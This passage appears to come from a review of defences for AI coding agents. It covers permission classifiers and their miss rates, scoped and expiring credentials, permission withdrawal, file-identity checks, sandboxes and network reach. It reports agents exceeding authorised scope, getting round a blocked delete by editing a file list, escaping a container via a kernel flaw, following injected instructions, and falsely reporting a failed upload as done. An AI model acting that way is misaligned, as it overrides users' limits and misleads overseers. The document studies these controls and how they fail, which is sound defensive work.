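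The risk can be above zero even when the score is zero. A common statistical rule of thumb is that if an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 720 trials, that is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios gives about 4%.

The comparison between companies also needs some caution because Anthropic commissioned it, the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and they left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the article appeared.

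Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta." In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post about that article, Willison (2026) says he would like to believe that claim but wants more independent confirmation. He accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the controlled study still got through.

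### The stress test with an 81% miss rate

The strongest evidence against relying on the classifier comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). It tested auto mode in spring 2026, soon after Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview.

The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the exact target often wasn't. For example, an agent might have to cancel a user's stale jobs on a shared cluster where other people had similar jobs. The other tasks were deleting old code branches, restarting services and clearing stored files. For every request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was authorised to touch. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

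Many of these actions never reached the classifier. Ninety-three of the 253 were direct file edits, which auto mode permits inside a project without review, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them. In a real system, such an edit may do nothing until another program acts on the list, but many server-management tools work that way. In an October 2026 description of auto mode by other researchers, edits inside the project still go ahead without review.

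Of the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate ones (31.9%). So the unreviewed edits explain only part of the problem. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, or about four more tasks out of 128.

Ji and colleagues say their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The figure also depends on the mix of tasks. Clearing out stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would be about 64%. The test used one model and ran each request once. A language model judged the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, so the current version's miss rate may differ.

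A classifier that doesn't receive tool outputs can't reliably determine whose job the agent is about to cancel. It can recognise that deleting a whole group of items looks risky, but a precise deletion of the wrong item looks routine. Anthropic's study tested whether the classifier could recognise actions that look risky, which it does well. Catching the deletion at PocketOS would have depended more on identifying the wrong target, because the agent had assumed that the volume belonged to staging. Claude Code's classifier might still have blocked that request, since nobody had asked for a deletion, but Crane was using Cursor and no one has tested the case.

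### Commands that hide what they do

Even a careful reviewer can miss harm that doesn't appear in the command. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second tool before running the tests, and that tool steals data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this, and would rather keep the data and the dangerous tools away from the agent.

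Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured a similar problem. In 102 tasks, a user asked the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that also deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing reviewed the commands. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The researchers used a different agent from Claude and ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the results apply to auto mode's design, not to the product Anthropic ships.

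Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a container with no internet access and then has a model review the changes. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. In one task, a database migration also removed three tables. The reviewing model detected that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

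The harm rate fell to 7.8% on the 102 dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without the report of what had changed, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the twins because it could not distinguish the safe tools from the harmful ones, a problem that a stricter reviewer would not have solved.

Like any other rollback, Caper's can't reach a remote database. A malicious tool could also behave well until it is running outside the test container, and Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt in this way. They designed both the system and the 102 tasks. Still, showing the reviewer the effects of a command seems more promising than asking it to read the same text more suspiciously.

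### Where a person's approval still helps

For routine commands on a developer's machine, the evidence favours the classifier over a prompt for every action. The objections to the controlled study could explain part of the gap of 75 percentage points, but probably not all of it. However, this evidence compares the classifier with how people usually respond to prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

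Claude Code lets a developer require approval for particular commands, such as those that publish code, and leave the rest to the classifier. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even near the start of a session, so making prompts rare is probably not enough. The content of the prompt may matter more. A person told that a command would delete three database tables knows what they are being asked to approve. Anthropic's testers had to work out the danger from the command itself, so their results don't show how well people would do with a prompt that described the consequences.

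## Experiments with narrower permissions and credentials

A person or classifier reviewing an agent's commands has to recognise every dangerous one, but a narrower credential can block a command that the reviewer misses. If a token can't delete a database, the service refuses the deletion even when a developer has approved it. It is hard to make permissions that narrow without stopping the agent from doing its job.

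### Four conditions on a request

A scoped credential amounts to a rule with four conditions. Every request has an operation *o*, such as reading or deleting, a resource *r*, an environment *e*, such as staging or production, and a time *t*. The credential lists the operations *O*, resources *R* and environments *E* that it covers, and the period *T* in which it is valid. The service accepts the request only if

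*o* ∈ *O* and *r* ∈ *R* and *e* ∈ *E* and *t* ∈ *T*,

where ∈ means "is in". A single failed condition is enough for a refusal.

Suppose a bookshop keeps its website and its order database with one hosting company. At 10:00 on a Monday, a developer creates a token to give the website a second domain. A coding agent working on something else finds the token and asks the host to delete the production volume that holds the orders. Each row of the table adds one restriction to those in the rows above it.

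| What the token covers | Deletion at 10:20 that Monday | Deletion three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| The whole account, with no expiry | Passes | Passes |
| Production only | Passes | Passes |
| Valid until 11:00 that Monday | Passes | Refused |
| The website only | Refused | Refused |
| Adding and removing domains only | Refused | Refused |

Restricting the token to production doesn't help here, because the live website is also in production. The expiry helps only if the agent finds the token after it has expired. Limiting the token to the website protects the order database, but the agent could still delete the website until the last restriction prevents that. Even then, the agent could take the site offline by mistakenly removing the shop's only domain, because the token is meant for removing domains. PocketOS's token was also meant for domains, but it was the kind shown in the first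 row.

Few real tokens are as restricted as the one in the last row. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose GitHub token lets it use every tool in every repository, whatever it is working on. It also cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. A developer therefore can't count on the agent to pick the smaller permission by itself.

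*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing an agent's permissions from the text of each task when someone assigns it. It argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because they couldn't reissue a person's access for every task, whereas an agent's task already arrives as text that a program can read. It adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. But other credentials may be stored on the same machine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the wording of a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may produce broader permissions than the user intended.

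### Tokens that expire

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker, a service that creates a new token for each approved action. If the action is to open one port in a firewall, the token can change only that firewall. Each token lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period available there.

Fifteen minutes is a hundred times as long as the PocketOS deletion took, so expiry does little to stop an agent that misuses a token immediately. It mostly limits the damage from stolen or forgotten tokens, which are common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. Of these, 2,117 were valid. If they had expired within an hour, hardly any would still have worked when somebody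 found them. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on static keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited, temporary tokens.

The broker has to be running whenever the agent acts, so a broker outage also stops the agent. A job that outlasts its token needs a new one partway through, which is awkward for an hour-long database migration. The broker can also create tokens for many systems, so a company has to protect it better than any single token.

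### An identity for each agent

A coding agent often logs in with its developer's keys, which makes the two indistinguishable to the service. If each agent has its own identity, the service's log shows which agent did what, and an administrator can cut off one agent without locking out the developer. OpenAI lost much of its ability to trace and cut off individual agents when many test runs shared one credential for its package server.

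In Ganesan's design, a separate program keeps a different key for each combination of agent and service, in secure hardware if the machine has it. A person signs a mandate that lists which services and actions the key covers, which actions need fresh approval, and when the mandate expires. When the agent wants to act, the program checks the mandate and signs the request. The service checks the mandate again, along with the signed request, and issues a short-lived token. The harness takes the service's address from the live network connection rather than from the model, so if hostile text steers the agent to an impostor, the agent has no key that works there. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so there are no results.

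An agent may also hand part of its task to a second agent. Ganesan requires the second agent's mandate to be a subset of the first agent's, and Hegelich and colleagues build the same principle into their guard with capability tokens. A capability identifies a resource and carries the right to use it, so a program without the token can't make a valid request. When an agent passes one on, each of *O*, *R*, *E* and *T* may shrink but not grow. For example, an agent that can write to two repositories until noon can let a helper read one of them until eleven, but it can't give the helper access to a third. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that although cryptography prevents anyone from widening the grant later, a model may have chosen the original scope badly.

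The standards are still unsettled. The authorisation section of one draft from early 2026 reads "TODO Security," according to *AIP* (2026), which promotes its own protocol. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the main approach is to treat an agent like a program running in a data centre rather than like a user, and the payments company Block has one of the first production systems of this kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes adding a token that names the person the agent works for, the task, the permitted tools and network destinations, a budget and an expiry. *AIP* objects that issuing certificates takes too long for agents that exist only briefly.

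Setup takes the most work, because each service has to register the agents and check their mandates. Mandates should interrupt people less often than prompts do, since routine actions need no further approval. But people still have to approve the mandate itself, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Ganesan has no data on whether people would read a mandate more carefully than a prompt.

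### Keys the agent never holds

An agent that holds even a narrow token can leak it, because text in its prompt can end up in a log, a tool call or a public comment. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a mediator that avoids this. The agent names a connector, such as "hosting account". The mediator then adds the key and sends the request to the address configured for that connector, so the agent never has the key and can't send it elsewhere.

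*Caging the Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents in healthcare. An audit there had found keys in shell settings, project files and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. The new design keeps the keys for GitHub, the model provider and other services in a second container beside each agent's own. An attacker who takes over the agent can only send requests through that container, which limits the requests' rate, size and destination.

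An agent may still be able to do harm with a key it can't see. If the bookshop's mediator added an account-wide key to every request addressed to the hosting company, the agent could delete the orders just by sending a request. A mediator therefore has to check the operation as well as hide the secret. *CapSeal* (2026) does this by accepting only web requests that fit a fixed pattern and, for remote servers, only listed machines and command templates. Somebody has to write those patterns for every kind of request the agent will need, and the agent can't continue if it needs one that nobody anticipated.

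### Permissions that end with the step

An agent may need a permission for only two minutes of a two-hour task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws such permissions when the agent no longer needs them. In one example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, then asks for the second file. The monitor grants the request because the task's contract, a list written beforehand, allows it. The monitor then cancels the permission when tests that it started itself pass, so the agent can't extend or end a permission by making claims about whether the work is finished.

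To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten.

On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for an ordinary allowlist. With only the starting permissions and no way to ask for more, the success rate was 21%, so most of the useful work depended on being able to request more. In one test on real Python projects, every setup completed all 14 tasks, but in a harder set PORTICO completed 31 of 42, compared with 42 of 42 when permissions lasted to the end. Some contracts ended a permission too early or offered no trusted way to reopen it, and sometimes the model didn't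 ask again.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the benefit of withdrawing permissions an agent no longer needs. It counts the permissions the agent holds but doesn't need at each step, then adds up the counts. For example, an agent might read a file, change a setting and send a message, with each step requiring a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two it doesn't need at each step, for a total of six. Withdrawing each permission after its step reduces the total to three.

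| When the agent holds permissions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them from the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| From first use until the end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only during the step that needs them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions on demand halves the total, but it does not remove permissions the agent no longer needs. At the third step, the agent holds the same two leftover permissions either way. Across 12 invented workflows, the average totals for the three methods were 26, 13 and 0. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the zero follows from how they defined the third method.

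They also ran a small model in a simulated mailbox, where a planted delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The message went out in all nine runs when permissions persisted between steps, and in none of three when permissions expired after each step. They had specified in advance exactly what each step needed. A real system has to work that out, and PORTICO left tasks unfinished when the contract was wrong about what they needed.

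### Removing one permission at a time

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a task needs a permission. It applies this test to the instruction files that many repositories contain for coding agents, where an attacker can easily add a request for more than the task needs.

In one example, the developer wants to rename a function, but the instruction file tells the agent to upload a project archive to an outside server first. A language model translates the file into three permissions, which let the agent read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions and then three more times, withholding a different one each time. The agent receives the same instructions in every run. If the renamed function passes the same tests without the connection, the task didn't need it, and Aletheia flags the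 file as suspicious. Testing *n* permissions this way takes *n* + 1 runs.

A successful run after removing a permission is evidence that the agent didn't need it only if the removal reduced the agent's access. Taking away permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder. Removing permissions one at a time also doesn't show which ones can be removed together. If two editing tools can each do the job, the agent can lose either one and still finish, but perhaps not both.

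In a September 2026 study, Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 instruction files containing attacks and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all 314 files with attacks and 3 of the harmless files (3.5%). Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents on average. At that speed and price, it would be practical to run the check when someone adds or changes an instruction file, but not before every command.

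All the tests used one model and one task, renaming a function, which needs very little access. Almost anything an attacker might add is unnecessary for that task, but so are many legitimate instructions, such as publishing the documentation after a change. The rate of false alarms was therefore presumably low partly because the harmless files required little access. The tests included only 85 harmless files, so even for files of the same kind, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Shi and colleagues accept that an unnecessary permission isn't proof of malice, and suggest testing each file against the tasks it was written for.

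### A file's name and the file itself

A rule that forbids a file usually identifies it by name, for instance .env, where many projects keep passwords. But the same file can sometimes be opened under another name, such as that of a symbolic link, a small file that points to another one. If notes.txt is a link to .env, a request for notes.txt doesn't match the rule, but the operating system follows the link and opens .env. On most Macs, .ENV and .env are the same file, so a case-sensitive rule about .env misses a request for .ENV. A link's target can also change after the check and before the file opens, so a request that passed the check can still open a forbidden file.

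Commey (2026) argues in *Names Are Not Objects* that many known exploits of coding agents have this form. In October 2026, Commey published ZTAC, a system that bases its decisions on the file itself rather than its name. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can't open project files, start programs or use the network by itself. It sends each request to a broker, which finds the file the request would open and records the file system's ID number for it. The broker then decides whether to allow the request, and checks the number again when it reads the file. Approvals are also tied to the file, so if a person approves reading a test certificate and the name later leads to the passwords, the approval no longer applies.

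Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against ZTAC and two simpler setups, and also reproduced the mechanisms of ten publicly disclosed incidents.

| Setup | Blocked | Held for a person to review | Succeeded | Of the ten incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of tools | 8 | 0 | 66 | Stopped none |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 18 | 0 | 56 | Stopped 4 |
| ZTAC | 58 | 14 | 2 | Blocked 7, held 3 |

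Both attacks that beat ZTAC hid a secret in traffic to an address the agent was allowed to contact. A rule about files can't prevent that, because the agent had permission both to read the secret and to send the message.

Commey also removed parts of ZTAC one by one. Five more attacks succeeded without the step that works out the real file, ten more without the sandbox around the agent itself, and 18 more without human approval. Distinguishing names from files therefore helps, but the two more familiar measures stopped more attacks. Human approval is also the least certain part, because Commey didn't test whether real reviewers would refuse. They would at least have better information than Anthropic's testers, because ZTAC displays the file the agent would really open.

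ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with 8 approval requests, but only 4 of 7 full workflows. The simpler setups completed everything. ZTAC doesn't let programs start other programs, which many build tools have to do. The delay is small, at about 4 milliseconds for a simple request and up to 18 more for starting a program.

*ParseGap* (Li, November 2026) found a related problem: a permission checker and the shell that runs a command can interpret the same command differently.

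### Files that only the compiler may read

A rule that covers exactly the right file isn't enough if one program should be allowed to read the file and another shouldn't. In Roy's fluid-flow solver, for example, the protected files can hold unpublished models, or models licensed to a research group on condition that it doesn't share the algorithms. The compiler needs to read these files, but if the agent reads them, their contents leave the machine in its transcript.

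None of the controls that Roy's harness enforces can express this rule, because they can refer to a user account, a path or the text of a command, but not to the program reading the file. An administrator could install a policy in the operating system's kernel that lets the compiler read the files and blocks the agent from reading them, but ordinary users of a shared machine can't. Even with this policy, the agent could still run the compiler and read lines from the files in its error messages. A complete solution would also have to limit what the compiler returns to the agent.

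Roy considers a broker the best approximation. The protected files belong to a second account, the agent submits a version of its code, and the broker builds it and returns a filtered result. If the broker returns only "passed" or "failed", the agent can't correct its own mistakes, and that ability is the reason for using an agent on this code. If it returns the error message, it reveals the line quoted in the message. Roy recommends a broker where the protected files rarely change, but not where people are still developing them.

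Roy's own setup accepts the error messages and leaves the route through the compiler open. It also interrupts a lot of other work. In seven weeks the harness refused 64 commands, and Roy classed only four as attempts on a protected target, though the true number may be higher. In 54 cases the agent had chained several commands together and one of them broke a rule, so the harness refused the harmless ones as well.

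### How far to trust designers' tests of their own systems

PORTICO, Aletheia and ZTAC all have promising results, but in each case the same people designed the system and the test. The results still have some value, though some deserve more trust than others.

The test design almost guaranteed a few of the results. PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in its main tests, but, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges, the same contract defined which actions the monitor forbade and which ones the scorer counted. Such a result shows that the software follows its contract, which is worth checking, but not that anyone can write good contracts for real work.

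The results also depend on the choice of attacks. Of Commey's 74 attacks, 21 targeted signed requests or approvals, or tried to bypass the broker. The simpler setups had no defence against these and blocked none of them. The command sandbox blocked 18 attacks, which is about a third of the other 53 but only about a quarter of all 74. This sandbox was also Commey's approximation of the ones vendors ship, rather than one of their products.

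Designers also fix the flaws their tests reveal, as Hegelich and colleagues did with their guard. Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building the test and reviewing the code, and fixed them all before the final count. Seven came from confusing a name with an object, the mistake ZTAC is meant to prevent. Commey writes that adding attacks kept revealing new flaws, so an untried attack probably has a better than 2 in 74 chance of succeeding. The ten reproduced incidents are somewhat stronger evidence because other people discovered them, although Commey knew about them beforehand.

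Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more convincing. PORTICO and the system it was compared with differed only in whether they withdrew permissions, so the difference in late reuse must come from that. Results that count against the author also deserve some trust. Santos-Grueiro reported unfinished tasks and Commey reported three failed workflows, and neither had a reason to exaggerate them. However, these figures come from small sets of tasks, and a team that works differently could lose more or less work.

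The next step is for outsiders to attack these systems with methods the designers haven't seen, as Apollo Research did with Anthropic's classifier, and for developers to use them on real projects for a few weeks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed criteria for such tests, and recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

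A team that issues scoped tokens can already test them by creating an empty volume and trying to delete it with the token meant for domains. This test would have shown Crane what his token could do.

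## Experiments with sandboxes and network limits

A narrowly scoped token limits what an agent can do on one service, but it doesn't protect files on the agent's machine or stop the agent from sending them to another service. A sandbox can do both. How well it works depends on how well it isolates the code from the machine and on which other systems the allowed network destinations can contact.

### From operating-system rules to microVMs

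To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send the kernel a request called a system call. A sandbox changes which of these requests succeed.

The lightest kind of sandbox adds rules to the kernel that already runs the machine. On macOS, both Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, a built-in framework. The harness supplies a profile of what a command may do, and the kernel applies it to that command and to every program it starts. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which starts a command with a restricted view of the machine. Some folders are read-only, others may be missing, and the network can be cut off. Codex also uses seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen system calls, which is optional in Claude Code. This kind of sandbox starts quickly and can use the compilers and packages already installed. But the machine also holds personal files, so someone has to decide which ones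 to hide.

A Linux container relies on many of the same kernel features as bubblewrap. The main difference is that a container has its own set of files, with nothing from the developer's machine unless someone adds it, so developers don't have to write rules to hide keys they never added. But a container shares the host's kernel, and OpenAI's agents escaped from one through a kernel flaw on 19 July.

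A microVM runs its own kernel on virtual hardware. Code that takes over this kernel must exploit another flaw to reach the host, usually in the program that emulates the hardware. The drawbacks are extra memory, a slower start and more setup. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as minimal for Claude Code's command sandbox on a Mac and high for a virtual machine. It also mentions a free Docker product that supplies a ready-made microVM. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agents' code on isolated machines, such as virtual machines, and to separate users who must not share data.

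A microVM does not limit the network by itself, as AISI found when its agents reached strangers' systems from virtual machines.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026. Once a developer turns it on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. They can read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the developer blocks specific ones. This broad read access is convenient for build tools, but it means the network limit has to stop commands from sending out the credentials they can read.

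Commands in the sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy outside it, which checks the name of each destination against a list of allowed ones that starts empty. When a command needs a new destination, the developer gets a prompt, or in auto mode the action classifier decides. If the developer has bypassed permission checks, the proxy allows any destination that isn't explicitly forbidden, unless someone has locked the list. A quarter of interactive sessions started with those checks bypassed, so some developers may have a much weaker network limit than they think.

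The proxy also relies on the destination name that a program gives it, and by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code may therefore be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out.

To protect individual keys more thoroughly, developers can have Claude Code give commands a placeholder instead of the real key. The proxy then inserts the real key into requests to chosen hosts, so a command can use the key without being able to read it. This feature requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic.

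The built-in file and web tools run outside this sandbox. So do local MCP servers, hooks (commands the harness runs at set moments) and any commands the developer exempts, all of which have the developer's full access. Docker, the usual program for running containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox, so a developer who needs it has to exempt some of its commands.

A command can also leave the sandbox after it fails there, because Claude may ask to rerun it outside. The developer or the classifier normally decides, but if an existing permission rule allows the command, it reruns without a prompt. Many users write broad rules to avoid prompts, and these can let commands out of the sandbox, although auto mode suspends the broadest ones. A developer can turn off these retries. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without one, unless a separate setting makes it exit instead.

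Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, virtual machine or similar sandbox that also covers file tools, MCP servers and hooks. In an earlier post, Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The long list of exceptions in its documentation supports the "high-maintenance" part.

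### Codex's sandbox

Codex has stricter defaults, with network access off. According to a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a local agent can write only to its workspace, which includes temporary folders, and must ask for permission before going beyond these limits.

The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. The setup phase installs packages and has access to the network and any secrets the developer has provided. Before the agent starts, Codex removes the secrets so the agent can't leak them and, by default, disconnects the network. If the agent later needs another package, it can't download it unless the developer has allowed internet access.

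Local users can also turn on network access, but that setting alone gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. To limit commands to listed destinations, users also have to turn on a network proxy.

Codex's proxy also checks DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. It blocks a permitted name that leads to a private address, because a command could otherwise use that name to reach an internal service. OpenAI calls the check "best-effort" and recommends enforcing limits at a lower layer as well if hostile DNS is a concern.

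By default, Codex's local sandbox is clearly more restrictive than Claude Code's setup, which relies more on a classifier that can allow actions a sandbox would have blocked. However, both descriptions come from the tools' makers, and neither includes results from attacks on the sandbox.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents. It bases this view on its own experience and gives no figures for how many attacks the controls stop.

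| Control | Reason | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Codex by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network access except to known-good destinations | An intruder could otherwise control the machine remotely or send out keys and source code | The list starts empty; the user or classifier can add to it | Network off |
| No writes outside the workspace | Some files elsewhere run automatically or redirect traffic, so changing them can defeat the sandbox | Commands can write to the project, a temporary folder and added folders | Commands can write to the workspace, including temporary folders |
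| No writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Hooks, skills and local MCP servers can run code outside the sandbox | Commands can't change Claude Code's settings, hooks and several other files | Version-control data and the agent's own folders are read-only |

The controls depend on each other. An agent that could change a hook's configuration might run code outside the sandbox the next time the hook ran, and neither the network limit nor the ban on outside writes would apply to that code.

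Claude Code is less strict than NVIDIA, which allows no user-approved exceptions for configuration files. If a version-control command fails because it needs to replace a protected file, Claude may offer to run the command outside the sandbox with the developer's approval. This makes it easier to merge a colleague's changes, but a developer who expects routine failures of this kind may also approve a harmful command.

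Neither product's documented list of protected files includes the instruction file that a project keeps for its agent. NVIDIA counts such files as configuration because someone who changes one can influence the agent in every later session. Some developers want an agent to update its own notes about a project, and protecting these files would prevent that. Requiring a person to review changes before the next session would keep some of that convenience.

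NVIDIA suggests that companies with many developers arrange the rules in tiers. The company forbids access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override that. The agent can freely read and write in its workspace, except for configuration files, and the company permits any specific outside access its tools need. The sandbox denies everything else unless a person approves it, and each approval should cover only one request. NVIDIA also recommends limiting what accumulates in a sandbox, because one used for months can gather source code and secrets from many tasks.

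### What a permitted destination can reach

GitLab analyzes the July escape in terms of transitive reach, which includes whatever an agent could contact by taking over the services on its allowlist. A small graph makes this reach easier to calculate.

Let *u* → *v* mean that *u* can contact *v*, and let *T* be the set of services that an agent could take over or trick into forwarding its requests. The transitive reach of a sandbox *S* is the smallest set *R* that satisfies two rules:

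1. If *S* → *v*, then *v* is in *R*.
2. If *u* is in both *R* and *T*, and *u* → *v*, then *v* is in *R*.

Suppose the sandbox can contact only a package server (*P*). The server can contact two public package registries (*A* and *B*), the company's internal secrets store (*M*), and the rest of the internet (*W*). Assume the agent can't take over either registry.

The first rule puts *P* in *R*. If the agent can take over *P*, the second rule adds *A*, *B*, *M* and *W*. A firewall that lets *P* contact only the registries removes the connections to *M* and *W*, so *R* contains only *P*, *A* and *B*.

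| | If the agent can take over *P* | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| *P* can contact anything | *P*, *A*, *B*, *M*, *W* | *P* |
| *P* can contact only the registries | *P*, *A*, *B* | *P* |

The sandbox's own list contains only *P* in all four cases, so someone who checks just that list can't distinguish them.

Repairing flaws in the package server moves the company from the left column to the right, which is worth doing, but the company can't be sure it has found every flaw. OpenAI repaired Artifactory on 6 July, and its agents had found another way through by 8 July. The firewall moves the company from the top row to the bottom, and it works even if the server has unknown flaws.

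The destinations that the firewall still allows can be dangerous. If an agent could also take over registry *A*, the second rule would add everything *A* can contact, which probably includes most of the internet. An agent could also send data out through a registry that accepts public uploads, without taking it over. The calculation gives the worst case for contact between machines, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much data could leave through each destination.

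Besides the firewall and blocked administration functions, GitLab recommends monitoring the package server. Its normal traffic varies little and is mostly short connections and small downloads. Long connections, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and calls to administration functions should trigger an alert.

The remaining measure is to treat any internal service that an untrusted sandbox can contact as if it were exposed to the internet. Staff often patch internal services more slowly, or let them work without a login, because outsiders can't normally reach them, but this reasoning fails once an agent can. The advice also applies to build pipelines and hosted sandboxes, where untrusted code can often reach internal services too.

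### A November 2026 test of combined defences

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested what happens when a strict sandbox blocks an upload the agent has to make. They gave a coding agent small tasks in a code repository, and some tasks required it to send a report to an approved service. In the attack runs, they put text in the project or in a tool's output to try to make the agent leak a fake secret or change a protected file.

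The study compared five setups. The first had no controls. The second had a guard, a program that checked each tool call's target before the call ran. The third had only a sandbox, which had no network access and made protected files read-only. The fourth combined the guard and the sandbox with a mediator, which ran outside the sandbox and sent requests to destinations the guard had approved. The fifth added a check for known secrets in each request.

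The researchers judged harm by what reached their test servers and which files had changed, so they didn't count a failed block as a success. They ran each task twice in every setup, first with 11 tasks (110 runs) and then with 30 (300 runs).

| Setup | Harmful attack runs, of 14 | Legitimate runs completed, of 8 | Harmful attack runs, of 36 | Legitimate runs completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
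| No controls | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Guard only | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Strict sandbox only | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| The same with a content check | 0 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

The first two columns of results come from the 110 runs and the last two from the 300.

The strict sandbox prevented all the harm that the researchers could observe, but every legitimate run that needed an upload failed. One of the four legitimate tasks in the smaller test needed an upload, as did six of the twelve in the larger one, so the completion rates were 75% and 50%. These rates depend on the mix of tasks and don't estimate how much work the sandbox would block for a real team. A developer whose agent only edits code and runs local tests might not be affected.

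The mediator restored every legitimate upload, but it also delivered secrets in two runs of the smaller test and four of the larger one. As Singh and Srinivasa point out, the guard had approved the destination without checking what the request contained. The sandbox still worked as configured, but the mediator had created a route around it.

The content check blocks only what matches its list of prohibitions. In the smaller test, it stopped the leaks without blocking any legitimate work. In the larger test, two runs on the same task still leaked a secret. In a separate set of 72 runs, the check stopped neither of the two attempts to send a secret out.

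### Checking what a request contains

In the 72-run test, Singh and Srinivasa also tried a rule that blocked all uploads and shell commands once the agent had tried to read a file containing secrets. The rule resembles Meta's suggestion that an agent should lose the ability to communicate before it opens private data. It prevented every leak they observed, but it also blocked harmless uploads and commands. A coding agent often has to read a configuration file early in a task, so this rule could keep it from finishing.

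In another experiment, the mediator accepted only a few exact messages. It blocked both attacks, but it also rejected both legitimate reports because they represented a line break differently from the approved text. After each of the four refusals, the agent falsely told the user that it had published the report.

The researchers then changed the mediator to accept harmless differences in formatting. It again stopped both attacks, and this time it let both legitimate reports through. A mediator can therefore apply default denial to the content of a request as well as its destination. But the evidence is four runs with one fixed public message, and the researchers had already seen why the earlier version failed. The method could suit a status report with a few standard fields, but it would be much harder to use for a code review, where nobody can list the acceptable sentences in advance.

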